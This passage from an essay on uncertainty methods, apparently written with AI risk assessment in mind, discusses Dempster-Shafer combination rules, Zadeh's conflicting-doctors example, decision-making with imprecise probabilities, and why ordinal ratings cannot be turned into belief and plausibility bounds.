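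Dempster's rule can also produce certainty from almost complete disagreement. In a 1984 example by Lotfi Zadeh, which Sentz and Ferson retell, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, and their probabilities for it multiply to 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and gives the tumour a belief of 1. Yager's rule gives the tumour a belief of 0.0001 and counts the rest as ignorance.

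Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. Each doctor gave one disease no chance, so if both are completely reliable, the tumour is the only diagnosis left. *Zadeh Example*, a worked analysis in the R programming language, assumes only that at least one doctor is right, and finds that meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99, and the tumour about 0.02. Dempster's rule gives a similar result if each doctor is only 90% reliable, with a belief of about 1% for the tumour and about 47% for each of the other two diagnoses.

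In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, an older paper now online, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) argue that the rule should be used to combine two sources only if some single set of cases could fit both. The doctors fail this test because the second doctor's diagnoses are incompatible with the first doctor's 99% chance of meningitis. Experts on AI risk who disagree this strongly may fail it too, in which case it is better to report their views separately than to merge them.

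### Does a decision need a single number?

Bayesians often object that people have to act, and that acting sensibly requires a single probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, challenges anyone who uses ranges to provide a good rule for making decisions with them. An example like Elga's shows why this is hard. Suppose an event has a probability between 10% and 80%, and someone offers two bets on it, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the first bet has a negative expected value if the probability is 80%, and so does the second if it is 10%. A cautious person might therefore refuse both, whereas someone with a single probability would always accept at least one.

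Philosophers have proposed rules that avoid some of these problems. Chandler shows that at least one version of imprecise probability satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle, though others don't. Bradley defends imprecise probabilities in a thesis on scientific uncertainty but still concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult. Choosing a single number doesn't remove the difficulty if the evidence gives no reason to prefer it. DiGiovanni argues that such a choice is more arbitrary than leaving the probability indeterminate.

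Many decisions don't require a choice within the range. Take the earlier example of a safety programme that costs 3% of the loss it would prevent. A government minimising expected loss should pay for the programme if the probability of catastrophe is between 4% and 40%, and should not if the probability is between 0.1% and 2%. If the range is 1% to 10%, the answer depends on which number the government picks. A single estimate of 5% would favour paying, but would hide the fact that the evidence leaves the question open. The range shows the government that better evidence could change its decision. If the government can't wait for that evidence, it can still pick a number, and critics can see how much the decision depended on that choice.

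Plausibility alone would be a poor rule for setting policy, though Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policies on AI. Plausibility is high for any danger that nobody has studied, so a government that ranked threats by it would tend to put the least understood ones first. Wide ranges are also hard to prove wrong. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends single probabilities partly because they show over time who makes accurate predictions. Asking for both a range and a best estimate would preserve that record.

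### Why ratings can't be converted into bounds

Belief and plausibility are amounts, because the values for evidence for, evidence against and ignorance must add up to 1, and adding them makes sense only if 0.2 is twice as much as 0.1. A rating gives only an order, so dividing it by the top of its scale doesn't produce a meaningful belief. Scenario P is rated 2 out of 5 for weakness of safeguards, which would give a belief of 0.4 that an attacker gets through. If the same five levels were coded 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50, their order would be unchanged, but the same calculation would give 0.04.

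The team would have to collect new information. If testers made 100 attempts to get past P's safeguards, of which 12 succeeded, 58 failed and 30 had unclear results, the belief that a randomly chosen attempt succeeded would be 0.12 and the plausibility would be 0.42. Those bounds would apply only to the test attempts, and experts would still have to judge how well those attempts represent real attacks.

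A panel's ratings can provide bounds on the share of assessors who support a given level, but not on how often attackers would succeed at that level. If four of ten assessors give a 4, three give a 3 and three write "3 or 4", then between 40% and 70% of the panel supports a 4. A range of levels carried through a decision table doesn't show how often attackers would succeed either.

Answers to Lohn's two questions aren't necessarily cardinal either. The die has sides to count, and a court can check how often a witness has been right. An expert who puts the evidence for human extinction at 0.2 has nothing similar to count or check, and may be using 0.2 to mean "weak". Lohn accepts that these answers deserve as much scepticism as probabilities, and that experts have had less practice giving them. Before using a 0.2 in a calculation, an analyst could ask the expert what further evidence would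 have made it 0.4.
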